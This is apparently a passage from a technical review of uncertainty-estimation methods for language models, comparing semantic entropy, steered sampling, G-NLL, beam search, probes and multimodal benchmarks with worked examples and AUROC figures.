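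Diversity-steered sampling uses an entailment model both to steer sampling and to cluster the answers, so errors that split one meaning could affect it twice. If the first answer is "Canberra" and the steering strength is 3, a restatement with a similarity of 0.95 keeps only 6% of its probability before rescaling, while a longer sentence about Canberra with a similarity of 0.3 keeps 41%. The steering would then favour a longer wording of the same answer, and the clustering step might count that wording as a new meaning. Importance weights can't correct this split. If the longer wording has 30% of the model's probability and gets its own cluster, the correctly weighted entropy estimate is 0.61, even though the model is certain of Canberra.

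Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to replace the entailment model. They sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B and had another model mark them right or wrong. Two right answers to the same question formed a matching pair, and a right and a wrong answer formed a pair that should differ. The encoder turns each answer, together with its question, into a list of numbers, and two answers go in the same cluster if their similarity exceeds 0.5.

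The new encoder was tested on three language models and three models that also accept images, with 20 ordinary samples per question and labels from a large model acting as judge. Changing only how answers were compared raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 and cut the comparison time from 1.18 seconds per question to 0.03. The best score using the new encoder was 0.76, against 0.68 for the best existing one.

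Semantic entropy improved by more than the average gain of 0.09 that Park and Cho report for steering over ordinary sampling. The two figures can't be compared directly because they come from different models and questions, but the improvement in semantic entropy required no new answers.

The baseline was unusually weak, though. On TriviaQA, ordinary semantic entropy reached only 0.577, and the new encoder raised it to 0.840. *The Illusion of Progress*, which also used a model as judge, reported between 0.71 and 0.85 for the ordinary method on the same question set. The low baseline could be partly due to the entailment model misjudging long answers. The training may also help for a reason that has little to do with meaning. Every matching pair consists of two right answers, so the encoder might learn to recognise agreement among right answers better than among wrong ones. Hoche and colleagues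 report that the encoder also groups identical false answers, which suggests this effect is limited.

### The probability of a single answer

Six months after the first SDLG preprint, three of its four developers argued that one answer may be enough to estimate uncertainty. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) proposes G-NLL, in which the model generates a single answer by greedy decoding, always choosing the most likely next token. The uncertainty score is −log p(answer), without length normalisation, and the method needs no entailment model.

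The justification starts from scoring rules, which grade a probabilistic forecast after the outcome is known. The logarithmic rule charges a forecaster −log p for an outcome to which it gave probability p. The average charge for a model's own predictions is then the entropy, which is hard to compute because it depends on every possible answer. The zero-one rule charges nothing if the outcome is the forecaster's most likely answer and 1 otherwise. Its average is

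1 − p(most likely answer)

This depends on only one string. G-NLL uses the negative logarithm of the same probability, which puts answers in the same order.

Greedy decoding can miss the most likely string. In the earlier example, it would start with "The" because most replies do, even though the most likely single reply is "Sydney".

The bigger weakness is that G-NLL doesn't account for meaning. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" 0.4, the G-NLL score is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If "Rome" replaces "It's Paris", the score is still 0.69, although the semantic entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.94. The score also tends to grow with the length of the answer, so labels that penalise long answers could make G-NLL look better than it is.

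Aichberger and colleagues report that G-NLL matches or exceeds established methods across many models and tasks. A later comparison by Ielanskyi and colleagues, who include all three of G-NLL's developers, is less favourable. With labels averaged over several judges, G-NLL ranked in the top three in 38% of the tests, compared with 56% for length-normalised semantic entropy. Choosing labels that favoured G-NLL would have raised its share to 69%. But in tests by Hoche and colleagues, the average entropy of the model's token choices in a single answer reached an AUROC of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for semantic entropy computed from 20 answers with ordinary entailment clustering.

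Single-answer probability may be less useful when a model reasons first. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B with reasoning added. On one of three benchmarks, the probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.81 for a count of the different meanings among sampled answers. If the probability covers the whole text, every choice of words in the reasoning lowers it, even choices that don't affect the conclusion. Llama 3.2 1B is very small, so the result may not hold for large models.

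Some of SDLG's strong performance with few answers may come from the probability of its first answer. With only one answer, the practical score in SDLG's experiments is −log p(answer). That first answer came from a beam search, so the score starts out very close to G-NLL (or to a length-normalised version of it). Reporting the AUROC of the first answer alone, next to the AUROC after each steered answer, would show how much the steering added.

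### Beam search as a source of different answers

Ordinary beam search also avoids returning the same string twice, and it needs no correction for steering if the software uses each string's own probability. It can be very efficient for short answers. Suppose a model answers with a single token and gives Canberra a probability of 0.80, Sydney 0.15 and Melbourne 0.05. A search with three beams finds all three cities and their exact probabilities, which give an exact semantic entropy of 0.61. Ordinary sampling needs 59 draws for a 95% chance of finding Melbourne.

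The advantage can disappear when the model has several ways to word the same answer. If four wordings of Canberra have probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and Sydney has the remaining 0.10, a search with four beams returns four versions of Canberra. Four random samples would include Sydney 34% of the time. A wider search would also find Sydney, but each extra beam takes about as much computation as sampling another answer.

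Both steered methods have been compared with diverse beam search, but the main comparisons leave out ordinary beam search with the strings weighted by probability. That baseline would be useful on question sets with short answers.

### Reading uncertainty from a model's internal states

A probe moves most of the computation from use to training. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a small classifier on a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes while processing each token. For each training question, they sample ten answers, calculate the semantic entropy, and use a threshold to label it high or low. The probe learns to predict this label from the hidden states of one answer. After training, a user needs only one answer and a very small calculation, but must have access to the model's hidden states.

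The training labels have the same limits as ordinary sampling. Kossen and colleagues use nucleus sampling at a level of 0.9, which can rule out rare meanings. Meanings missed by chance matter less than they would in a single score, because the probe can average over many similar questions. A developer could in principle train a probe on corrected estimates from steered sampling instead, and would then need the steering only to make the training labels.

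Hidden states may also contain signs of uncertainty that the answers don't show. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a maths question for a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B. The sampled answers agree on a wrong result, so the semantic entropy is low, but the hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy would, if accurate, also give a low score here and miss the error. Catching it would take a probe trained on whether answers are right, which requires labelled answers.

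### Which cheap score works depends on the answer

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas et al., 2026) has the widest recent comparison of how much computation the methods need. It tests twelve models that answer questions about images, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives each method's average AUROC for three answer lengths and its computation relative to generating one answer. P(true) prompts the model to assess whether its own answer is true. Kernel language entropy replaces semantic entropy's clusters with graded similarities between answers.

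| Score | Cost | Short | One sentence | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy, at temperature 1 | 2× | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| P(true) | 2× | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, 5 answers | 6× | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 answers | 11× | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy, 10 answers | 11× | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Doubling the number of ordinary answers from five to ten raised the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.02 to 0.04. Grading the same ten answers by similarity raised it by about as much again, without generating more text. A simple rule that uses token entropy for short answers and P(true) for longer ones needed only about twice the compute of generating one answer, and it matched kernel language entropy's overall AUROC of 0.74. On long answers from the largest models, P(true) reached 0.76, compared with 0.72 for kernel language entropy.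 The datasets with longer answers are small, with 60 to 218 questions each. The main results don't include SDLG or diversity-steered sampling.

Ordinary samples repeat themselves most when answers are short, and multiple-choice answers fell into only 1.4 to 2.3 clusters on average. But when a single token decides the answer, steering isn't needed to find the alternatives, because the model's probabilities for that token already include them all. If a model gives Canberra 0.80, Sydney 0.15 and Melbourne 0.05, its token entropy is 0.61, the same as its semantic entropy, and the software can calculate this without making the model write "Sydney" or "Melbourne". This shortcut fails for longer answers, where the meaning depends on many tokens and token entropy's AUROC dropped from 0.75 to 0.57.
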